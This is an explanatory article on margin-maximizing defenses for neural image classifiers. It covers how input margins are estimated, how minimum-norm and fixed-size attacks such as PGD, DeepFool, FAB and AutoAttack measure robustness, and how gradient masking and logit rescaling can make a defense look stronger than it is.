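# Testing margin-maximizing defenses against strong and adaptive attacks

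## What is a margin defense, and what would show that it works?

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary test pictures, but they often mislabel a picture that someone has altered on purpose, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. They have proposed hundreds of defenses since 2013.

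Some of those defenses, called margin defenses, train the network so that its decision boundary lies farther from the training pictures, in the hope that it will also lie farther from new ones. A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary consists of the surfaces where the regions meet. A small perturbation can change a picture's label only if the boundary is close to that picture. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) traces the idea to the support vector machine, a classifier popular from the late 1990s, which in its linear form picks the boundary with the widest gap to the training data. Most tests of margin defenses on neural networks use two small collections of pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs in ten classes).

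### Scores and distances

A network computes a number, called a logit, for each class on every input and predicts the class with the largest logit. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest of the others. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it takes almost no computation. But because it is a difference between outputs, it doesn't directly measure how much an attacker must change the input to change the prediction.

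The input margin, or simply the margin, is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write it as

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the network misclassifies x + δ,

where x is the input, y its true label and δ the perturbation. An input that the network already gets wrong has margin zero.

"Length" depends on the choice of norm. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Defenders also state a perturbation limit, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that an l-infinity limit of ε means the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε. Widely used values come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial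 Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017): 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255 (hence the usual notation 8/255). Limits above half the pixel range are not sensible, because an attacker could then turn every image the same uniform gray, and no classifier could tell them apart.

The margin of a correctly classified input is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. An attacker limited to perturbations of length at most ε can therefore change the prediction if the margin is smaller than ε, but not if it is larger. So the network's true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and whose margin exceeds ε.

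A network with a larger average margin can still get fewer pictures right under attack at a given ε. Suppose one network has a margin of 5/255 on each of four pictures, while another has margins of 1/255, 1/255, 9/255 and 13/255, for a higher mean of 6/255. At ε = 4/255, the first network gets all four pictures right under attack and the second gets two. At ε = 8/255, the first gets none right and the second still gets two. Carlini and colleagues list both the average minimum distance and the worst-case loss within a fixed limit as accepted measures of robustness, and a training method can improve one while worsening the other.

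### A case with an exact answer

The margin is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and chooses the class by the sign of the score. With two classes, the score is the difference between the two logits, so for an input of the positive class it is the logit margin. If such an input has a score of 10, an attacker has to lower the score by 10, and a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes it by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂.

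In the l2 norm, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite the weights (3, 4). Each unit moved in that direction lowers the score by √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 10/5 = 2, and the perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6). In the l-infinity norm, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full amount. Each unit then lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the margin is 10/7, about 1.43.

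*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) states and proves the general rule, which is to divide the absolute score by the dual norm of the weights. For a perturbation measured in the lp norm, the dual is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l2 is its own dual and the dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of absolute values. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which implies that a perturbation of length r changes the score by at most r times the dual norm of the weights.

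This toy case shows that a defense can increase the logit margin without moving the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights and b by ten gives weights of (30, 40) and a score of 100. The logit margin is ten times larger, but every prediction stays the same and the l2 margin is 100/50, which is still 2. Robustness also depends on the norm. With a perturbation limit of 1.5, this input is safe in l2 but vulnerable in l-infinity, so a robustness claim has no definite meaning unless the norm is specified.

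### Why a deep network has no such formula

Guo and Zhang call an analytic expression for the margin of a deep network "very challenging, if not impossible" to derive. The reason is easiest to see in networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. When a unit switches, a different such function applies, and the network's decision boundary bends where these linear pieces meet.

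The division rule still works within one piece. At a given input, it divides the logit margin by the (dual) norm of its gradient with respect to the input, which gives the linear margin estimate. Croce and colleagues showed that this estimate is the true margin if the nearest decision hyperplane of the local piece is no farther away than the edge of the piece. If the edge is closer, the linear piece guarantees safety only as far as the edge, and the estimate may be too large or too small. The edge is nearly always closer in ordinarily trained networks. Across nine such networks, on three data sets, Croce and colleagues could establish the exact l2 margin this way for at most 1.12% of test points, and for the three convolutional networks the figure rounded to zero.

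One could instead search all the pieces. A naive search over a network with n ReLUs splits into as many as 2ⁿ sub-problems. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks studied in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had only 300 ReLUs each, but 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. *Reluplex* also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. Approximation is hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest l1 perturbation for a network of n neurons.

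These are worst-case results, and they don't apply to some special cases. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a convex program that efficiently computes the l2 distance to the boundary for two-layer networks with polynomial activations. The networks people train on CIFAR-10 are much deeper.

### PGD and adversarial training

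Without a formula, researchers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made common. It needs a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attacker starts at a random point within ε of the picture and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. PGD is a fixed-size attack, so any misclassified point within ε counts as a success, regardless of its distance from the original picture. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε from the original picture, without the random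 start.

In each round of adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on the current batch of pictures, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. Formally, the trainer looks for the weights that minimize the average of the maximum loss within ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and ε = 8. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of unperturbed test pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

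Adversarial training uses the same ε for every training picture, however close the picture lies to the boundary. According to an analysis by Ding and colleagues, if a picture's margin is already larger than ε, the training raises a lower bound on that margin. If the margin is smaller than ε, the training instead raises an upper bound, which does not force the margin itself to grow.

Margin defenses try to increase the distance from each input to the decision boundary. Since nobody can compute this distance exactly at each training step, they use substitutes. Some methods increase a linear estimate of the margin. Others separate the classes in the logits, or in the internal features from which the last layer computes the logits, on the assumption that this also increases the input margin. Others run an attack until it finds a point on the boundary, then lower the loss at that point, which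 moves the boundary outward. Example-weighting methods keep adversarial training but give more weight to images with a small estimated margin. Certified methods increase a provable lower bound on the true margin.

### What an attack or a certificate proves

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance r from a picture, the margin is at most r, because the nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than this one. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses this upper bound to measure how far pictures lie from the boundary. A minimum-norm attack tries to make the bound as small as possible. In the linear example, the perturbation (−2, −2) takes the score from 10 to −4, which proves that the l-infinity margin is at most 2, while the true margin is 1.43.

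For one traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues could compute the true l2 margin on nearly all of the 12,630 test pictures. They compared it with the length of the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, then the state of the art. On 18.5% of the pictures, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than the true margin, and the largest excess was 235%.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within distance r changes the prediction, so the margin is at least r.

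A failed attack gives neither bound. In the linear example with an l-infinity limit of 1.5, an attacker who moves only the first coordinate lowers the score to 5.5 and fails, yet the perturbation (−1.5, −1.5) is within the limit and lowers the score to −0.5. Attacks in real evaluations can miss adversarial examples in the same way. Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack within ε. It includes inputs whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so it is an upper bound on the share that the network would classify correctly under every attack within ε. At the same ε, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

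With enough computation, a certificate can close the gap. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tested an MNIST classifier at an l-infinity limit of 0.1, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test samples and certifying all the rest. The classifier's true robust accuracy at that limit is therefore 95.62%, which no future attack can lower. Such exact results are rare. For a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Croce and colleagues could establish only that between 52.5% and 88.5% of test points were vulnerable or already misclassified. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measures the gap as a distance. On CIFAR-10, the certified lower bound on the margin was 1.5 to 2 times smaller than the upper bound from PGD, and on MNIST it was up to 5 times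 smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. These results come from only ten samples per data set.

Claims that a margin defense beats plain adversarial training often compare two upper bounds on robust accuracy. The defense may have the higher bound only because the attack worked less well on it, not because it is more robust. A certificate can show which network is more robust. Croce and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose error at 2/255 is provably at most 54.2%, while attacks had pushed the error of an ordinarily trained network to 91.0%. Where certificates are too loose to separate the networks, the case for a defense depends on how strong the failed attacks were.

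An evaluator can easily run a weak attack by accident. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that FGSM measured the boundary poorly around points away from the training data, because the gradients there had shrunk almost to nothing. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defense, with full knowledge of how it works and within the norm and perturbation limit claimed for it. They consider tests with non-adaptive attacks of very limited use.

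Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test for attacks. They keep all of a defended network except its last layer and train a new last layer to separate points well inside the ε-ball around a picture from points on its surface. This guarantees that the modified network has an adversarial example within the ε-ball, so any adequate attack should find one. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

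## How do minimum-norm attacks measure a margin?

A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest perturbation δ that makes the network mislabel x + δ while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly because, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, the misclassification requirement isn't differentiable. A point either satisfies it or doesn't, so there is no slope to follow. Each attack therefore replaces the requirement with something that has a gradient. This choice largely determines how much the attack's distance exceeds the margin.

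### DeepFool: repeated linearization

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace the network with the linear function that matches it at the current point, because the linear problem has an exact answer. For two classes with score f, the shortest step to the linear function's boundary is

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

The length of the first step is the linear margin estimate. The attacker takes the step, linearizes the classifier again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so the attacker lengthens the sum by 2% at the end. With more than two classes, each step goes to the nearest linearized boundary between the original class and another class.

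On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average DeepFool perturbation had an l2 norm 3.0% that of the image, compared with 3.9% for an older penalty method and 13% for FGSM. DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image, while the penalty method took more than seven seconds. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. For example, if a classifier with two inputs has the score 2 − x₁ − x₂² and the attack starts at (0, 0), the gradient there is (−1, 0). The linear approximation therefore depends only on x₁, and DeepFool moves straight to (2, 0), where the score is zero. It reports a distance of 2, or 2.04 after the 2% stretch, but the boundary point (0.5, 1.22) is 1.32 from the start.

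*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies another reason DeepFool's perturbations can be too long. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool adds up steps that are each perpendicular to a different linear approximation of the boundary, so their sum may not be perpendicular to the real boundary. The paper proposes SuperDeepFool, which adds a projection that turns the perturbation toward the perpendicular. Even a perpendicular perturbation can be too long. The one to (2, 0) in the example is 50% longer than necessary.

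### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty with a searched weight

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, aim at a chosen wrong class t and penalize the network's failure to predict it. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes out their l2 objective, which in terms of δ is to minimize

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −k ).

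Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and k sets how confidently the network must predict t. With k = 0, the penalty is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and it reaches zero at the boundary. The attacker keeps each pixel in the valid range, between 0 and 1, by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusting w.

The constant c sets how heavily the objective weights getting a wrong label against keeping the perturbation short. The linear classifier from earlier has a score of 10, which falls by 5 for every unit moved in the best l2 direction. After a move of length r, the objective is r² + c(10 − 5r) until the boundary at r = 2. With c = 0.4 the minimum is at r = 1, where the score is still 5, so the attack fails. The minimum lies on the boundary only when c is at least 0.8. A very large c causes a different problem, because the penalty dominates the first descent steps and moves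 the point far across the boundary, and the distance term brings it back slowly.

Because the best c varies between images, the attacker repeats the minimization for several values of c and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. Most implementations allow 10,000 steps by default, according to Cinà and colleagues. Measuring a margin also requires a separate run for each wrong class (nine on CIFAR-10), because the nearest boundary could belong to any of them.

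The l-infinity version needs a further change because the l-infinity norm depends only on the most altered pixel, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. The attacker instead penalizes every pixel change above a threshold τ and lowers τ as the attack succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks found adversarial examples for every image. Their perturbations can still be longer than the true margin, since the descent may settle in a local minimum or run out of steps, and the search over c may miss the best value. In Croce and colleagues' traffic-sign comparison, the attack overestimated the true margin.

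### DDN and FMN: a length that adapts

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) avoids the search over c with an attack called DDN, which updates the perturbation's direction and length separately. The attacker first takes a step along the normalized loss gradient to get a new direction. The attacker then makes the perturbation a little shorter than before if the network mislabeled the last point, or a little longer if it didn't.

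Suppose the length changes by 5% each time. In the linear example, where the margin is 2, a perturbation of length 2.1 in the best direction succeeds, one of length 1.995 fails, and the attacker next tries about 2.09. The search stays near the boundary, and the attacker keeps the shortest perturbation that succeeded. Rony and colleagues report l2 distances comparable to Carlini and Wagner's in as few as 100 iterations. DDN can still overestimate the margin if the gradients lead it to a part of the boundary that is closer than the parts around it but not the closest overall, and shortening the perturbation doesn't correct this.

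The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack applies a similar idea to the l0 (number of changed pixels), l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as two alternating steps. One lowers a limit on the perturbation's length as long as the network mislabels the point, and the other moves the perturbation toward misclassification within that limit. The limit starts at infinity so that the search is unrestricted in its first steps.

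*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced the FMN attack and claims that it consistently finds smaller perturbations than competing attacks in l0 and l1. In l2 and l-infinity, the norms that matter for most margin defenses, the paper claims only that FMN matches them, especially on robust networks whose gradients may be misleading.

### FAB and Brendel–Bethge: staying near the boundary

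FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), starts from the same linearization as DeepFool but keeps looking after the first success. (It later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard ensemble with fixed settings.) At each iteration the attacker linearizes the boundary around the current point xᵢ and projects two points onto it, xᵢ itself and the original picture x. Apart from a slight overshoot, the next point is a weighted average,

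xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x),

where P is the projection, restricted to valid pixel values. The first term reaches for the boundary from wherever the search now is, and the second pulls the search back toward the part of the boundary nearest the original.

If the network mislabels the new point, the attacker records its distance from x, moves part of the way back, and continues. At the end, the attacker briefly searches between x and the best point for a closer crossing. The attacker can then restart from random points.

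Restarts can help FAB avoid getting stuck. In the curved example, both projections at (2, 0) return (2, 0), so FAB would stay there. From (2, 0.1), the projection of the original lands at about (1.93, 0.39), which draws the search along the boundary toward the true nearest point. Both projections rely on the linearization, so FAB can still stop too far away when the linearization approximates the real boundary poorly.

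The Brendel–Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts at a distant image that the network already mislabels and follows the decision boundary toward the original image. Each step solves a small optimization problem to find the direction along the boundary that brings the point closest to the original, within the valid pixel range and a limited region around the current point. The rationale for following the boundary is that gradients are most likely to be reliable near it. The result can depend on the starting image, since a different start may lead to a different part of the boundary.

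### From distances to robust accuracy

One run of any of these attacks gives a distance d for every test input, with d = 0 for inputs that the network already gets wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the robust accuracy at every ε in terms of these distances:

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs with d > ε.

Suppose an attack finds distances of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 14 on five inputs, in units of 1/255. Only the last two exceed the limit ε = 8, so robust accuracy there is 40%. The same distances give 80% at ε = 4 and 20% at ε = 10, without running the attack again. If a better attack reduces the distance of 9 to 7.5, robust accuracy at ε = 8 falls to 20%. It stays the same at ε = 4 and ε = 10, because the reduction affects only limits from 7.5 up to 9.

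The area under this curve over all ε is the mean distance, which is 7.4 for the first attack and 7.1 for the second.

A fixed-size attack such as PGD gives one point on the curve per run, but an evaluator can turn it into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues double ε after each failure or halve it after each success until they have bracketed that value, and then bisect. Ding and colleagues use a related search, AN-PGD, during training.

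### How far do the attacks fall short?

The cleanest comparison is with a distance proved to be minimal. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computes one using Reluplex, the exact verifier by Katz and colleagues. The method keeps a lower limit, below which no adversarial example exists, and an upper limit, the distance of the closest one found so far. Reluplex checks whether the network has an adversarial example within some distance between the two. If so, the upper limit drops; if not, the lower limit rises. Narrowing an interval of 10/255 to 0.01/255 by halving takes ten checks, but each is an instance of an NP-complete problem, and in 2017 verifiers could handle only networks of a few hundred nodes.

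Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minimum distances for MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex in the l-infinity norm. Exact computation is still infeasible for the large CIFAR-10 networks, so studies of those networks compare attacks with each other instead.

The largest such comparison is AttackBench. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, using the entire CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They took the shortest distance that any attack found for an image as the best known distance for that image.

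Their score compares areas under the robust-accuracy curve. Let A be the accuracy on unperturbed pictures and ε₀ the limit at which the best known distances bring robust accuracy to zero. The score is

(A·ε₀ − area of the attack) / (A·ε₀ − area of the best known distances).

For the five inputs above, A is 1 and ε₀ is 14. If the improved distances are the best known, the first attack scores (14 − 7.4)/(14 − 7.1), or 96%. An attack can therefore score 96% even when its estimate of robust accuracy at one particular ε is off by a factor of two.

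Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, the best l2 attacks were DDN and APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, both at 92.9%. FMN reached 90.8% and DeepFool 40.6%. In l-infinity, a version of APGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn led with 97.6%. No attack matched the best known distances everywhere, which is a good reason to run several and keep the shortest result for each picture. The averages hide large differences between networks, as these l2 scores show:

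| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | k-winners-take-all network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| FMN | 97.6% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 26.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| APGD with a search over ε | 96.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The Brendel–Bethge scores probably reflect the software more than the method. On these three networks, the implementation made more than 600 forward passes per picture but at most two backward passes, so it seems to have used those passes to look for a starting image. On another network, where it made 178 backward passes, it scored 78.5%. The paper that introduced the attack reported that it beat competing attacks in almost all cases, but that paper tuned every attack extensively, whereas Cinà and colleagues used default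 settings.

Other attacks' scores also depended on the implementation. In l1 on CIFAR-10, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a popular library scored about 26%. The library ran five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search could reach small perturbations. One implementation of the Carlini–Wagner l-infinity attack found an adversarial example for every picture on one network but scored only 0.6%. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every picture, so checking for a 100% success rate can catch gross errors but reveals little about the distances.

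Scionis and colleagues then built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, choosing the combinations on 17 networks and testing them on 13 others with 1,000 pictures per network. At the usual l2 limits, ensembles with 12,000 passes per picture gave robust accuracies no higher than AutoAttack's on all 13 networks and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. In l-infinity, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on only five networks, and AutoAttack's robust accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average, although it never used more than 6,691 passes. For a claim about one l-infinity limit, a good fixed-size test is therefore at least as strong as these ensembles and needs fewer passes.

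### What the whole curve reveals

Many margin defenses are claimed to move the boundary away from inputs at many distances, but a test at one ε counts only the inputs whose margins cross that value. The earlier comparison of margins on four pictures showed that a gain at that ε can come with losses at other limits and a smaller mean margin. A minimum-norm test reveals such losses.

Published defenses do change rank in this way. On CIFAR-10 in l2, Scionis and colleagues compared a network trained against l-infinity perturbations with one trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together. At the usual limit of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and the second 58.9%. At larger limits the order reversed, and the second network had a slightly larger area under the whole curve. Such reversals beyond the usual limit were rarer in l-infinity, where the study found only one,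 between two ImageNet networks.

Scionis and colleagues also propose a shortcut for rejecting weak defenses. More computation can only shorten the distances found, so a new defense's curve can only fall. If an attack that uses little computation already puts that curve below the curve of an established defense tested with the full ensemble, they reject the new defense. This is sound only if the established defense's curve is nearly exact, since a better attack might lower that curve too.

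### When the gradients mislead

Every attack in this section depends on gradients, which can be a poor guide to where a network's boundary is. In the linear example, a score of 10 and a gradient of norm 5 gave the right distance, 2. If a nonlinear network has the same score but a gradient of norm 0.05 at the input, DeepFool's first step has length 200. If that step ends in a region with a different label, DeepFool stops and returns a huge distance, however close the nearest boundary was. DDN rescales the gradient, so a small norm does not hurt the attack, but a wrong direction does.

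The last column of the table shows how this can distort a measurement. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the input changes, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. FAB found adversarial examples for 98.2% of the test pictures on this network but scored only 1.2%, because nearly all of them were far from the original pictures. An evaluator who had used only FAB or DeepFool would have concluded that the network had very large margins. On the other two networks in the table, FAB was within two percentage points of the best attack listed.

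APGD exposed the error here because it found much shorter perturbations. If every attack in a comparison failed in the same way, the best known distances would also be too long, and all the scores could look excellent. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles, which contain only gradient-based attacks, do not faithfully evaluate defenses that hide their gradients or use non-differentiable parts. They propose adding attacks that use only the network's outputs and including the distances these attacks find when taking the minimum for each image.

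## How can a margin-trained network make an attack fail without being robust?

Gradient attacks struggled with the k-winners-take-all network because its output jumps as the input changes, but such attacks can also fail on a smooth network. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking.

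The gradients failed because some defenses passed the picture through a step with no derivative, some added randomness, and some ran a long loop of computations in which the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues found ways to attack all three kinds. For a step with no derivative, they ran the network unchanged but substituted a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For random networks, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which did not depend on masking, still had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

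A margin-trained network can mask its gradients without any of these devices. Even when every layer is differentiable, the gradient an attacker computes will vanish if the logits are far enough apart.

### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss. Number the true class 1 and write z₁, z₂, … for the logits. The network's probability for class i is

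pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

and the loss is

L = −log p₁ = −z₁ + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

A small increase in z₁ changes the first term at rate −1 and the second at rate p₁. A small increase in any other logit zᵢ changes only the second term, at rate pᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = (p₁ − 1)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + p₃∇z₃ + …

With only two classes, p₁ − 1 equals −p₂, so this becomes

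∇L = p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁), with p₂ = 1/(1 + e^g),

where g is the logit margin. The expression in brackets is the direction that closes the gap between the two logits fastest. The factor p₂ only sets the gradient's length. At a gap of 5 it is about 0.0067, which does no harm, because PGD in the l-infinity norm uses only the sign of each component.

The harm comes from rounding. Most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At a gap of 50, p₂ is 1.9 × 10⁻²². The computer can store p₂ but not 1 − p₂, so it rounds p₁ to exactly 1, as it does for any gap above about 17. The true-class term (p₁ − 1)∇z₁ is then zero, and only p₂∇z₂ remains. At a gap of 120, p₂ is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, far below the smallest positive number in single precision (about 10⁻⁴⁵), so the rival's term becomes zero as well.

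Suppose that raising one pixel by a unit raises the true class's logit by 3 and the rival's by 1. The attacker should lower this pixel, since that closes the gap between the logits by 2 per unit. At a gap of 5, the computed gradient is 0.0067 × (1 − 3), which is negative, so PGD lowers the pixel. At a gap of 50, the computed gradient is 1.9 × 10⁻²² × 1, which is positive, so PGD raises the pixel and widens the gap. At a gap of 120, the computed gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. If every pixel has a zero gradient, the attack stays at its starting point however many steps it runs.

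Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that anyone can produce this failure by rescaling the logits. As the linear example showed, multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change any prediction or input margin, but it increases a logit gap of 5 to 50 if the constant is 10, and to 120 if it is 24.

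This can also happen unintentionally. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified training image keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows, so training can lower the loss by making the logits larger. The same is true of a margin defense whose loss falls as the logit margin grows. Other losses don't depend on the logits' scale, so training can drift toward very large logits.

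### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated robustness claims on the cross-entropy loss, badly chosen step sizes, and evaluators who relied on a single kind of attack. They built AutoAttack to let evaluators avoid these problems without tuning. It consists of two versions of PGD with an automatic step size, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The automatic version of PGD, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel may move. The attack then halves the step when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and it halves the step size in either of two cases:

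- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the smaller later steps refine the best point. Each step also adds a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

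Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single version of PGD. Changing the loss made a bigger difference. APGD with the DLR loss left 48.53%.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. The loss is

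DLR = −(true logit − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

With logits of 10, 7 and 4, where the first belongs to the true class, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. If the attacker changes the logits to 9, 8 and 4, the loss rises to −1/5 = −0.2. At 8, 9 and 4, the prediction is wrong and the loss is +0.2. Multiplying the original logits by 100 gives 1,000, 700 and 400, but the loss is still −300/600 = −0.5. The factor of 100 cancels at every input, so it doesn't change the gradient either. The cross-entropy gradient at 1,000, 700 and 400, however, would be exactly zero in single precision.

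Instead of raising cross-entropy, an attacker could lower the logit margin, as Carlini and Wagner do. The margin loss doesn't saturate the way cross-entropy does, but extreme rescaling could in principle still cause numerical problems. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR loss on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses cross-entropy in one version of APGD and a targeted form of DLR in the other. In the targeted form, the attacker aims at nine wrong classes, one at a time. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes; on data sets with more classes, they are the nine with the highest logits on the original image. The targeted form needs a different denominator. If the attacker aimed at the third class in the example, the loss above would be −(10 − 4)/(10 − 4) = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as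 the order of the logits didn't change, so the gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

Targeting each class in turn can make an attack much stronger. On a network trained with feature scattering, robust accuracy was 48.96% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 37.29% under the targeted version. AutoAttack also runs FAB against nine target classes and counts a success only if the perturbation is within ε.

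Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. In the l-infinity version, the attacker shifts a randomly placed square of pixels as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if it brings the picture closer to misclassification. The squares shrink during the search, which ends after 5,000 trials. *Square Attack*, the paper that introduced the attack, distinguishes this kind of iterative search from drawing random points within the allowed region, because each trial builds on the best result so far.

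AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fail on five of ten pictures, but only three pictures resist both. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and together they give 30%.

In the main evaluation, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l2. They used the original networks when available and otherwise retrained them with the published code. They tested each network on the full test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure for 48 of the 49 networks, and more than 10 points below it for 13. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts, which took much more computation.

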